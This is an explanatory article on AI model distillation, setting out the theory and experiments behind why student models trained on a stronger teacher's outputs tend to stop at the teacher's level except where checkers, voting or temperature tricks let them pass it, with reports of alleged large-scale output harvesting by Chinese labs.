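# Why AI models trained on a stronger model's outputs overtake it in checkable tasks and rarely elsewhere

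## Students, teachers and the claim to be tested

Distillation trains an AI model, the student, on the answers, scores or judgments of another model, the teacher. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and some also train models on the outputs of competitors' models. Many people in the field expect students to overtake their teachers mainly in mathematics and programming, and to stay behind them in writing, judgment and open-ended research.

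Two exam questions show where that expectation comes from. A mathematics competition might ask for the remainder when you divide $7^{2026}$ by 100. The answer is 49. Suppose the teacher gets this right six times in ten and otherwise makes an arithmetic mistake (the figures are illustrative). A student that imitates the teacher's worked solutions will learn the mistakes along with the method. But the student can also write a hundred solutions of its own, a short program can compare each final number with 49, and further training can make the solutions that matched more likely. The student may end up right nine times in ten without any further input from the teacher.

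A student model can also write a hundred essays on whether the Treaty of Versailles made a second European war likely, and some may be better than anything its teacher would have written. But no program can pick out the better ones, so somebody has to read them. If the teacher does the reading, the student learns to write essays that the teacher rates highly, which are not necessarily better than the teacher's own.

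### How a language model learns

Training begins with pre-training, in which developers feed the model an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines credits this stage with the model's language use, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a model that follows instructions and works through problems.

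The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them. This works much like pre-training, but with a smaller and better chosen set of texts. Either people or another model can write the examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a judge, meaning a person or model that gives an opinion, or a checker, an automatic procedure like the comparison with 49 that does not depend on the teacher's opinion. Training with a checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Residual Advantage* (2026) defines as training a model on its own sampled solutions while a checker scores the final answers. In a year-end review excerpted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher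 Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the major new stage of training to emerge in 2025.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing because the model learns so little from each attempt. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether its mistake was in the order of operations or the sums. The company compares this to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is the result of the game. Even so, American developers now use more than half of their computing resources for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

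RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes two meanings of "distillation". In the technical sense, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token at each step. In the everyday sense, a weaker model is trained on a stronger model's outputs. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders cannot do the technical kind with a rival's model, because companies that sell access over the internet don't expose the probabilities. In principle, this matters less than it might seem, because training on enough sampled answers pursues the same objective as matching the distribution directly, as Thinking Machines notes. Below, "distillation" covers both.

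Ordinary distillation has the student study the teacher's answers, like a beginner watching a grandmaster. The beginner sees excellent moves in positions that a beginner never reaches. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the answers while the teacher rates every token of them. In the version that Thinking Machines describes, the quantity that training pushes down is

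$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\text{student}}(\text{token}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token})\right],$$

averaged over tokens that the student itself produced. It reaches zero when student and teacher behave identically.

Copying of this kind can take very little compute. Thinking Machines reproduces a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A small Qwen3 model scored 55.0% after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of GPU time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours. So even in mathematics, where checkers are plentiful, a model still well short of its teacher reached a higher score by learning from that teacher, with about a tenth of the GPU time. The case for checkers therefore has to rest on results from models near or above their teacher's level.

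### Who the followers are

A follower is a developer that trains partly on the outputs of stronger models made by other companies. The best known are Chinese. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic later put the figure at more than 180 million messages, collected by five Chinese firms over five months.

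OpenAI has made similar accusations. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) covered its complaint against Moonshot in September. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relayed allegations that both firms had trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's flagship. These are claims, or reports of claims, by competitors with a commercial interest in the matter. Reuters instead reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents. Its review, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that companies and universities routinely used American models to write training data.

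Developers outside China arguably distill too. Lambert used large amounts of synthetic data for Olmo 3, an American model, and says that training on data from any model you don't own is arguably distillation. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, Kevin Xu (2026) distinguishes independent Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, which are short of good data, from labs inside large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which can use data from their parent companies' products.

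According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, developers who train on a stronger model's answers mostly use them in an early round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on the order of a million prompts, to give their own model an initial way of reasoning. They then add more data, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning of their own. Because copying is only part of the finished model's training, the teacher ceiling, the claim that a student trained only by copying ends at or below its teacher's quality, doesn't directly apply to it.

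### What counts as overtaking

People who argue about whether students overtake their teachers often mean different things by it.

- Beating the actual teacher: the student does better, on a kind of task, than the model version whose outputs it learned from.
- Beating the newest model: the student does better than the best model the source company has released by the time of the comparison.
- Beating one benchmark: the student scores higher on a single standard test, whatever happens elsewhere.

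Unless a sentence below states otherwise, "overtaking" means beating the actual teacher.

In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, the security writer Lebovic (2026) tested GLM 5.1, a Chinese model whose alleged teacher is Claude Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 outdid Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that were not public, but it lost to Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the allegation is right, GLM 5.1 beat its teacher in that field but not the newest model. The Hindustan Times reports that experts compare the Chinese laboratories to a water-skier who never passes the boat, a comparison that describes the race with the newest model. A follower could overtake every teacher it ever had and still trail the newest model, because training takes months and the source company keeps releasing newer models in the meantime.

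A high score on a single benchmark is the weakest evidence that a student model has overtaken its teacher. A White House memorandum that Lebovic quotes says that distilled models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" but do not match the original's full performance. One high score is consistent with both claims, since a developer can tune a model to a well-known test.

Beating the actual teacher is the clearest of these notions but the hardest to establish from outside, because followers seldom name their teachers. When Anthropic released a new Claude in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The resulting model may therefore have had two Claude versions as teachers, and the fair comparison would be with the stronger one. Lambert doubts that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, was a teacher for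 Moonshot's Kimi K3 or the later GLM-5.2, because the dates don't fit. He adds that the best teacher is often a smaller and less obvious model. Controlled experiments avoid the problem because the researchers pick the teacher.

### The claim in four premises

The view that students overtake in some fields and stall in others rests on an argument that people rarely write out in full:

1. Copying drives a student toward its teacher's level.
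2. Going reliably past that level takes a signal of quality that does not come from the teacher.
3. Mathematics and code supply such a signal cheaply.
4. Writing, judgment and open-ended research do not.

Therefore followers overtake their teachers in mathematics and code, and in writing, judgment and open-ended research the teacher is the effective ceiling.

Some people make a much stronger claim, with no exception for mathematics. Xu writes that the student model "can never be more capable than the teacher model", but he partly qualifies this in the next sentence, saying that smart and hardworking students do end up ahead as long as humans are the ones building AI. Here he seems to mean the laboratories rather than the models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, made a softer claim when he told his staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil. According to a Chinese technology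 blog's paraphrase, quoted by the Hindustan Times, distillation lets a company keep closing the gap with the leaders but makes it "difficult to truly surpass" them. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reaches much the same conclusion. It finds that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up, and that only its own innovations give it a chance of taking the lead.

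Lambert disagrees, and cites Anthropic's models as a counterexample. Claude Sonnet, the mid-sized model, was for a time ahead of Opus, the large one, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. This is a fair reply to the claim that students never overtake their teachers, but by his own account the teachers were internal Opus checkpoints (versions saved during training). These may have been better than the Opus that customers could buy, so it is unknown whether Sonnet overtook its actual teachers.

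The premise about copying has the most direct support. Epoch AI lists scores for four models that DeepSeek made by distilling its reasoning model R1 into Qwen models of different sizes. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, and the students, from largest to smallest, scored 72.6%, 69.7%, 55.5% and 28.9%. All four also trailed R1 on two other tests. But every student was smaller than R1, so the scores don't show how much of the gap came from copying and how much from size.

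The argument is most open to challenge at its second premise, that a student needs an outside signal to pass its teacher. There is good reason to believe this premise, because a student that has become better than its teacher no longer matches it, so plain copying penalises the improvement. The training method in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) copies the teacher only where a checker's result supports it, because unconditional copying can reinforce the teacher's bad habits and erase correct behaviour that the teacher would not have produced. Yet Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, got an 8-billion-parameter student past its 30-billion-parameter teacher with no checker in the training objective. The student averaged 76.11% over six mathematics tests, against the teacher's 73.82%. Their method sets the strength of each update from how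 the student's own earlier post-training had changed it, and uses the teacher only to confirm the direction. That is arguably still a signal from outside the teacher, but it doesn't require a checker, so if methods like it work in mathematics, they might also work for essays.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is good evidence for the premises about which fields supply the signal. In it, DeepSeek's researchers attribute their success to hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier (a checker) and enough computing power, and concede that dependable automatic scoring is difficult to build for tasks such as writing. For tasks without a reliable signal, they used human-written examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

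A checker does not guarantee that a student will overtake its teacher. *Residual Advantage* cautions that a student can learn only from successful solutions it already produces occasionally, and that much of the gain in practice comes from sharpening abilities the model already had. In the remainder problem, a student that never reaches 49 learns nothing from the program that checks for it.

DeepSeek's fallback also clarifies the premise about writing. People can judge essays independently of the teacher, so a signal exists. But collecting their verdicts takes time and money, and readers disagree about essays, whereas programs checking whether an answer is 49 do not. The premise holds only if these verdicts are too expensive or too unreliable to train a student to surpass a strong teacher, and both their price and their reliability can change.

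## Why copying a teacher tends to stop at its level

The first premise, that copying drives a student toward its teacher's level, follows from the quantity that training minimises. When a developer fine-tunes a student on a teacher's answers, that quantity is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p_{\text{student}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

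where $x$ is a question and $y$ an answer that the teacher gave to it. The student pays a penalty for every teacher answer, and the penalty is larger the less likely the student was to give that answer itself. For each question, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}_{\text{entropy of the teacher}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{p_{\text{student}}(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

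The entropy measures how varied the teacher's answers are, so training the student can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the student gives every answer exactly as often as the teacher does, and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, whether or not the teacher's answers are correct.

Suppose the teacher answers the earlier remainder problem with 49 six times in ten, and otherwise miscounts the power and gives 43 or 7 (the figures are again illustrative).

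| Answer | Teacher | Exact copy | Better student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 (right) | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 43 (wrong) | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 7 (wrong) | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cross-entropy loss | | 0.90 | 1.26 |

The more accurate student has the higher loss on the teacher's answers, because it rarely makes the teacher's most common mistake. More training on those answers would push its accuracy back toward the teacher's 60%.

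Models trained on human text also copy its errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because its training data makes that answer likely, which means the training objective rewards the error.

### How far short the copy falls

In practice a student never reaches the minimum exactly, and small differences can matter a lot in a long answer. Researchers worked this out for imitation learning, which trains a system on an expert's demonstrations, long before anyone distilled language models. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical result. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each of which can cost between 0 and 1, and the student departs from what the expert would do with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Then

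$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost.

The square arises because one mistake can lead to others. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is measured in situations that the expert reaches. After one wrong step, the student may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and may do badly at every remaining step. The student has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

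Suppose a student slips on average once in a thousand steps. For a 100-step proof, the bound allows up to $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ extra lost steps. For a 10-step proof it allows only 0.1, so making the proof ten times longer raises the limit a hundredfold. The actual loss depends on whether the student can recover. If every slip ruined the rest of the proof, the expected loss on the 100-step proof would be about 5 steps. If the student always recovered at the next step, it would be about 0.1.

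Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The student attempts the task, the expert marks what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and the student then trains on those corrections as well. If the expert could recover easily from any single wrong step, the student's extra error grows with the task's length $T$ rather than with $T^2$. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. On-policy distillation applies much the same idea to language models.

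More recent theory is kinder to plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed students that train on the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy above and the standard loss for language models. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{shortfall} \le 8R\cdot\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

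Here the shortfall is the teacher's expected reward minus the student's, $R$ is the most reward one attempt can earn, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate students training chooses between. The bound does not depend on the length of the task. If a correct final answer earns one point, so that $R=1$, and the logarithm is 50, then 10,000 demonstrations keep the student within 4 percentage points of its teacher, whether solutions take ten steps or a thousand.

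This result assumes that one set of parameters handles every step, as in language models, and that some candidate student can reproduce the expert exactly. It is weaker for experts that vary their answers, as language models usually do. The main part of the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many demonstrations.

Both theorems limit how far a student can fall below its teacher. Neither directly limits how far it can rise above it, and Foster and colleagues point out that their expert need not be a good one. But an intermediate step in their analysis does limit the rise. The squared Hellinger distance (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the student's answers and the teacher's is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, and their average rewards can differ by at most $R$ times the unsquared distance.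 With the same figures as before, 10,000 demonstrations keep the student within about 10 points of the teacher in either direction, and a million keep it within about one. This nearly proves the teacher ceiling, but only for students that can represent their teacher and questions like those they trained on.

Most students are smaller than their teachers and can't copy them exactly. The student that matches its teacher most closely isn't always the best student of its size. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) constructs a case where the teacher outperforms every possible student, yet the student that matches it best remains a fixed distance from the best student of that size, however much data it gets. Similarly, a beginner who copies a grandmaster's opening can end up in positions they can't handle, and would win more games with a simpler one.

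### Self-play does not escape the limit

A student could instead try to improve by competing with itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this, called SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and had it answer prompts from its training set. They then trained the next version to prefer the reference answers in the data to the model's own answers, and repeated the cycle.

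SPIN raised the model's average on a public leaderboard of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset produced no improvement or made it worse.

But Chen and colleagues also proved that their training objective reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers. At that point the two sets can't be told apart, so training has nothing left to correct. A Go program can keep beating earlier versions of itself indefinitely because the rules determine the winner, whereas SPIN always counts the reference answer as the winner, even when the model's answer is better. "Strong" in the paper's title therefore means as strong as the data. If a stronger model wrote the data, SPIN is another way of approaching that model's level.

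### When the teacher scores the student's own answers

On-policy distillation also changes how the student learns from the teacher, but the goal is still to match the teacher. It minimises a KL divergence with the roles of student and teacher swapped, averaged over the student's own answers. The version above penalises a student mostly for failing to write what the teacher would write, while the swapped version penalises it mostly for writing what the teacher wouldn't. Both are zero only for an exact copy, so in the remainder problem the better student still gets a penalty of about 0.24.

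Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* with an experiment on JustRL-1.5B. This model was made by taking the smallest Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and improving its mathematics with further reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues used the original, weaker model as a teacher for the improved one, and the student fell back almost exactly to its level before the reinforcement learning. When they repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to about the same level.

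The second result is easier to explain if distillation teaches the student to match a distribution than if it passes on ability. Li and colleagues infer that the two teachers favored nearly the same continuations in the situations the student got into, although the larger teacher was better at carrying them out. A teacher's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how well its student will perform.

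They also found that the teacher's advice gets less useful as answers get longer. They cut off long student solutions at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher raised accuracy by 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 when it took over after 16,000. DAgger's guarantee depends on an expert that can recover from the student's mistakes, and late in these solutions the teacher mostly could not.

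*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much copying holds the student back when developers combine it with a reward for correct answers, as they often do. If imitation has weight $\lambda$ relative to reward, then near the optimum the student settles a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the way from the best settings for reward to the best settings for imitation. Its loss in reward is proportional to the square of that fraction. With equal weights, the student stops halfway and loses a quarter as much reward as it would under pure imitation. With $\lambda=0.1$, it loses less than 1% as much. The paper presents this as a local approximation, not a theorem about real networks.

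Their remedy was to use the teacher only for questions on which all of the student's attempts had failed. A student that is right 10% of the time fails sixteen attempts in a row about 19% of the time. For a student that is right 30% of the time, that falls to 0.3%, so the teacher's influence fades as the student improves. On a set of science questions, this method averaged 70.3% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for reinforcement learning alone. The teacher was a running average of the student itself, with the correct solution added to its prompt, so the gain doesn't measure what a stronger model could teach.

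### Moving toward a better teacher can make a student worse

A student can also lose ground on the way to a teacher that is better than it is. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, proved this for a single choice of next token in a partly written answer. For each possible token, let $A$ be the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, and let $Q$ be the chance that the student gets the final answer right if it writes that token and then finishes the solution by itself. Now shift the student's probabilities a small amount $\epsilon$ toward the teacher's. The initial rates of change are

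$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{d\epsilon} = -\mathrm{Var}(A), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{reward}}{d\epsilon} = \mathrm{Cov}(A, Q).$$

The variance is positive unless student and teacher already agree, so the KL divergence always falls at first. The reward rises only if the covariance is positive, which means the teacher tends to give more probability to tokens from which the student can reach a correct answer. If the covariance is negative, the student becomes more like the teacher and gets fewer answers right.

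In the remainder problem, suppose a student uses a theorem about remainders half the time and otherwise lists the powers of 7 until the last two digits repeat. If it succeeds 30% of the time with the theorem and 70% of the time with the list, it is right half the time overall. The teacher handles the theorem well and chooses it 80% of the time. A student that copies this preference without the teacher's skill with the theorem is right only $0.8\times30\% + 0.2\times70\% = 38\%$ of the time.

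The proposition holds the student's later steps fixed, but in real training they change too. If the student eventually learned to use the theorem as well as the teacher does, the preference would help. So the result concerns the course of training and doesn't show that the student ends up below its teacher.

One result from Xu and colleagues' own experiments fits poorly with a strict ceiling. Their teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had improved with reinforcement learning, averaged 46.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary on-policy distillation took a 1.7-billion-parameter student to 42.7%, below the teacher as expected. But it took a student of the teacher's own size to 48.4%, and that student beat the teacher on all seven benchmarks. This was a single training run, and the margin on one benchmark was only 0.3 points, so the result calls for some caution, but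 seven wins out of seven are hard to attribute to luck. The student wasn't an exact copy, so it may not have kept all of the teacher's errors, and random errors can partly average out in training. When the researchers used a checker to give more weight to teacher corrections that agreed with the outcome, the smaller student reached 46.2% and the larger one 50.8%.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

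Early models distilled from commercial chatbots fell too far short of their teachers for a ceiling to matter. In the spring of 2023, several groups claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT by fine-tuning small open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, largely conversations users had posted online.

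Models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned to write confident, well-organised answers in its style, but on tests of factual knowledge, general academic knowledge and programming they were no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. In blind comparisons, crowd workers still rated about 70% of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and often missed the factual errors. Adding more imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger model did.

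Imitation worked much better on narrow tasks. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model only on ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 trivia-style questions, its accuracy on such questions quickly approached ChatGPT's. They concluded that copying a particular skill is far more feasible than copying a whole model, and that open developers should focus on building better base models.

Later students did much better in mathematics. The largest Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME. Xu and colleagues' smaller student went from 3.3% to within 4 points of its teacher, though part of that rise probably came from learning to present answers properly. These students started from stronger base models, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended, and learned either from reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions that set out each intermediate step, or from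 token-by-token feedback on their own solutions. Unlike a trivia answer, which teaches one fact, a worked solution shows a procedure that also applies to other problems.

The two kinds of copying also work well together. Li and colleagues trained a small student on 200,000 solutions written by its teacher before applying on-policy distillation, and it did consistently better than a student that skipped the first stage. The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for distillation in general, though it still describes what happens when a weak model copies a wide range of short answers. Its raters' mistakes also remain a warning for fields in which people's impressions are the only test.

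### What exactly the limit applies to

All of these results concern the distribution of answers in the training data. When a developer trains on everything the teacher writes, that distribution is the teacher's own. But a developer can also discard some of the answers, and the student then minimizes the same loss by matching the answers that remain instead of the teacher's full distribution.

In the remainder problem, the teacher is right 60% of the time, but a developer who keeps only the solutions ending in 49 trains the student on answers that are all right. Imperfect selection also helps if it favours right answers over wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, a careless reader who keeps all the right ones and half of the wrong ones is left with 60 right and 20 wrong, so 75% are right. If the reader instead throws out half of each kind, the proportion stays at 60% and the student gains nothing.

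Selecting a teacher's best outputs can help with essays as well as arithmetic. A student trained on only the best tenth of its teacher's essays could write better on average than the teacher, if someone could tell which essays those were. But selection can't add what the teacher never produces. If none of the teacher's solutions to a problem reaches the correct answer, the developer has nothing to keep.

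## Passing the teacher without any checker

On some questions, counting a teacher's answers can replace checking them. If the teacher's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, its most common answer is more reliable than any single answer, so a student that learns the most common answer can beat its teacher. This is the simplest counterexample to the premise that a student needs an outside signal to pass its teacher.

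### Averaging out a teacher's errors

Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time on every question, its attempts are independent, and it has only one wrong answer to each question. A developer asks each question five times and keeps the majority answer. That answer is right whenever at least three of the five attempts are, which happens with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2+\binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4+0.6^5\approx 0.68.$$

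With 25 attempts, the majority answer is right about 85% of the time. A student trained on these majority answers therefore learns from more accurate data than the teacher's single attempts, which are right 60% of the time. Voting works even better when the wrong answers differ, as 43 and 7 do in the remainder problem, because the wrong votes are split among several answers.

The developer can get a similar effect without a vote by lowering the student's sampling temperature after training. At temperature $\tau$, the model raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $\tau=1$, an exact copy of the teacher answers 49, 43 and 7 in the teacher's proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%. At $\tau=0.5$ the proportions become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at $\tau=0.25$ the copy gives the correct answer, 49, 94% of the time. The student still minimised the ordinary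 distillation loss, so all of the gain came from the change in sampling.

Both tricks favour the teacher's most common answer, so they help only on questions where that answer is right. The three teachers below all score 60% overall, again with one possible wrong answer per question.

| Teacher's accuracy | One attempt | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% | 85% |
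| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 60% | 58% | 51% |
| Always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Voting makes the teacher in the middle row worse because the majority is usually wrong on the harder half of the questions. It has no effect on the teacher in the last row. If that teacher has learned a false theorem, it will make the same mistake all 25 times, and the student will copy it.

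A student that has learned the teacher's majority answers may be better than the teacher answering once, but no better than the teacher answering 25 times and taking the most common answer. Anyone who can query the teacher can do this, or lower its temperature. Such a student is still useful because it needs only one attempt, but it hasn't gone beyond what the teacher could already do.

### Chess models that outplay the players they copied

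Error averaging is easier to see when people supply the data, because human teachers don't have a temperature setting. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) on games from Lichess, a free chess site. Each model saw only games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It learned to predict the next character of the written game record, without seeing the rules, the board or the players' ratings. The records included each game's result, but training did not reward the winner's moves.

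The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced strengths. With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the temperature setting was essential. If each position in the data comes from a player picked at random from the group, a perfect copy plays each move as often as the group does. Its expected score is therefore the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature gets past this limit if and only if always playing the most common move beats the best player. The paper gives two cases where it does: a single player who is right apart from random slips, and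 a group of players who each know a different part of the game and guess elsewhere.

In the actual games, most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably for most of a game and then blundering. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move avoids most of the blunders.

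The failure at 1500 also fits this explanation. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Stronger players' moves did vary less, although the researchers could measure this only in positions that came up often, which leaves out most of the middle game. They also caution that their result shows errors cancelling out and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could devise.

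### Voting with a language model as the teacher

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, applied the same idea to language models. They asked the teacher each question many times at low temperature and accepted an answer only if more than 70% of the attempts gave it. They fine-tuned the student on the teacher's solutions that ended in the accepted answer. They then sorted the student's own solutions by whether they reached that answer, trained a second model to score solutions on that basis, and used the scores for reinforcement learning. The training used no correct answers from outside the teacher.

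In one small counterexample, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 83.02% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 80.97% for its 8-billion-parameter teacher. Both models ran at temperature zero, always picking the most likely next token, so the teacher's lower score did not come from unlucky random sampling.

The student's lead didn't extend very far. On GSM-Plus, which alters the same kind of problem to test whether a model understands it, the student scored 64.24% and the teacher 68.19%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional and academic knowledge, the student led by 0.14 points, which is too small to mean much. The teacher gave no reliable majority answer to nearly half of the MMLU-Pro questions. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher that scored 93.18% on GSM8K, the same student reached only 82.64%. The researchers also used a validation set to choose which saved version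 of each student to keep, so if they scored it against the true answers, the choice relied on a little outside information.

All of these methods need answers that can match. Twenty-five solutions to the remainder problem produce a few distinct numbers, and a program can count how often each appears, but twenty-five essays on the Treaty of Versailles will all be different, so there is no majority essay to learn from. Lowering the temperature does work on essays, but it favours the teacher's most typical wording, which may be cleaner than its average wording without being more insightful.

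If a teacher instead says which of two essays is better, its answer is one of two options, and a student can learn from many such answers. The student might become a better judge than its teacher this way, and researchers at OpenAI tested a similar idea in 2023.

### Weak teachers and stronger students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they used small models to teach large ones, with models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The experiment has three steps:

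1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new questions, mistakes included, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}},$$

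where the ceiling is the accuracy from step 3. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and the same measure, as does other work that followed.

Students beat their teachers almost everywhere, but by very different amounts. On 22 language datasets covering subjects such as common sense, ethics and sentiment, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers and more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. That share also fell as the student grew. Burns and colleagues raised it by training in stages, with each model teaching a slightly larger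 one.

The last task was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Companies use such models as judges when they train chatbots. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest to judging essays, and a weak teacher's labels helped least on it. Additional training on the replies themselves, ignoring which ones people preferred, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, which still left most of the gap.

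Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to abilities the student already had. A large model trained on much of the internet can probably distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, and the teacher's labels mainly serve to specify that task. They also tested a training method that encourages the student to keep its own predictions when they conflict with the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It didn't help on every dataset, and for smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training.

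That explanation also implies that adding more of the teacher's labels eventually hurts the student. With unlimited labels, plain training should produce a perfect imitation of the teacher and a PGR of zero, as the researchers point out. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the PGR on the language datasets and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

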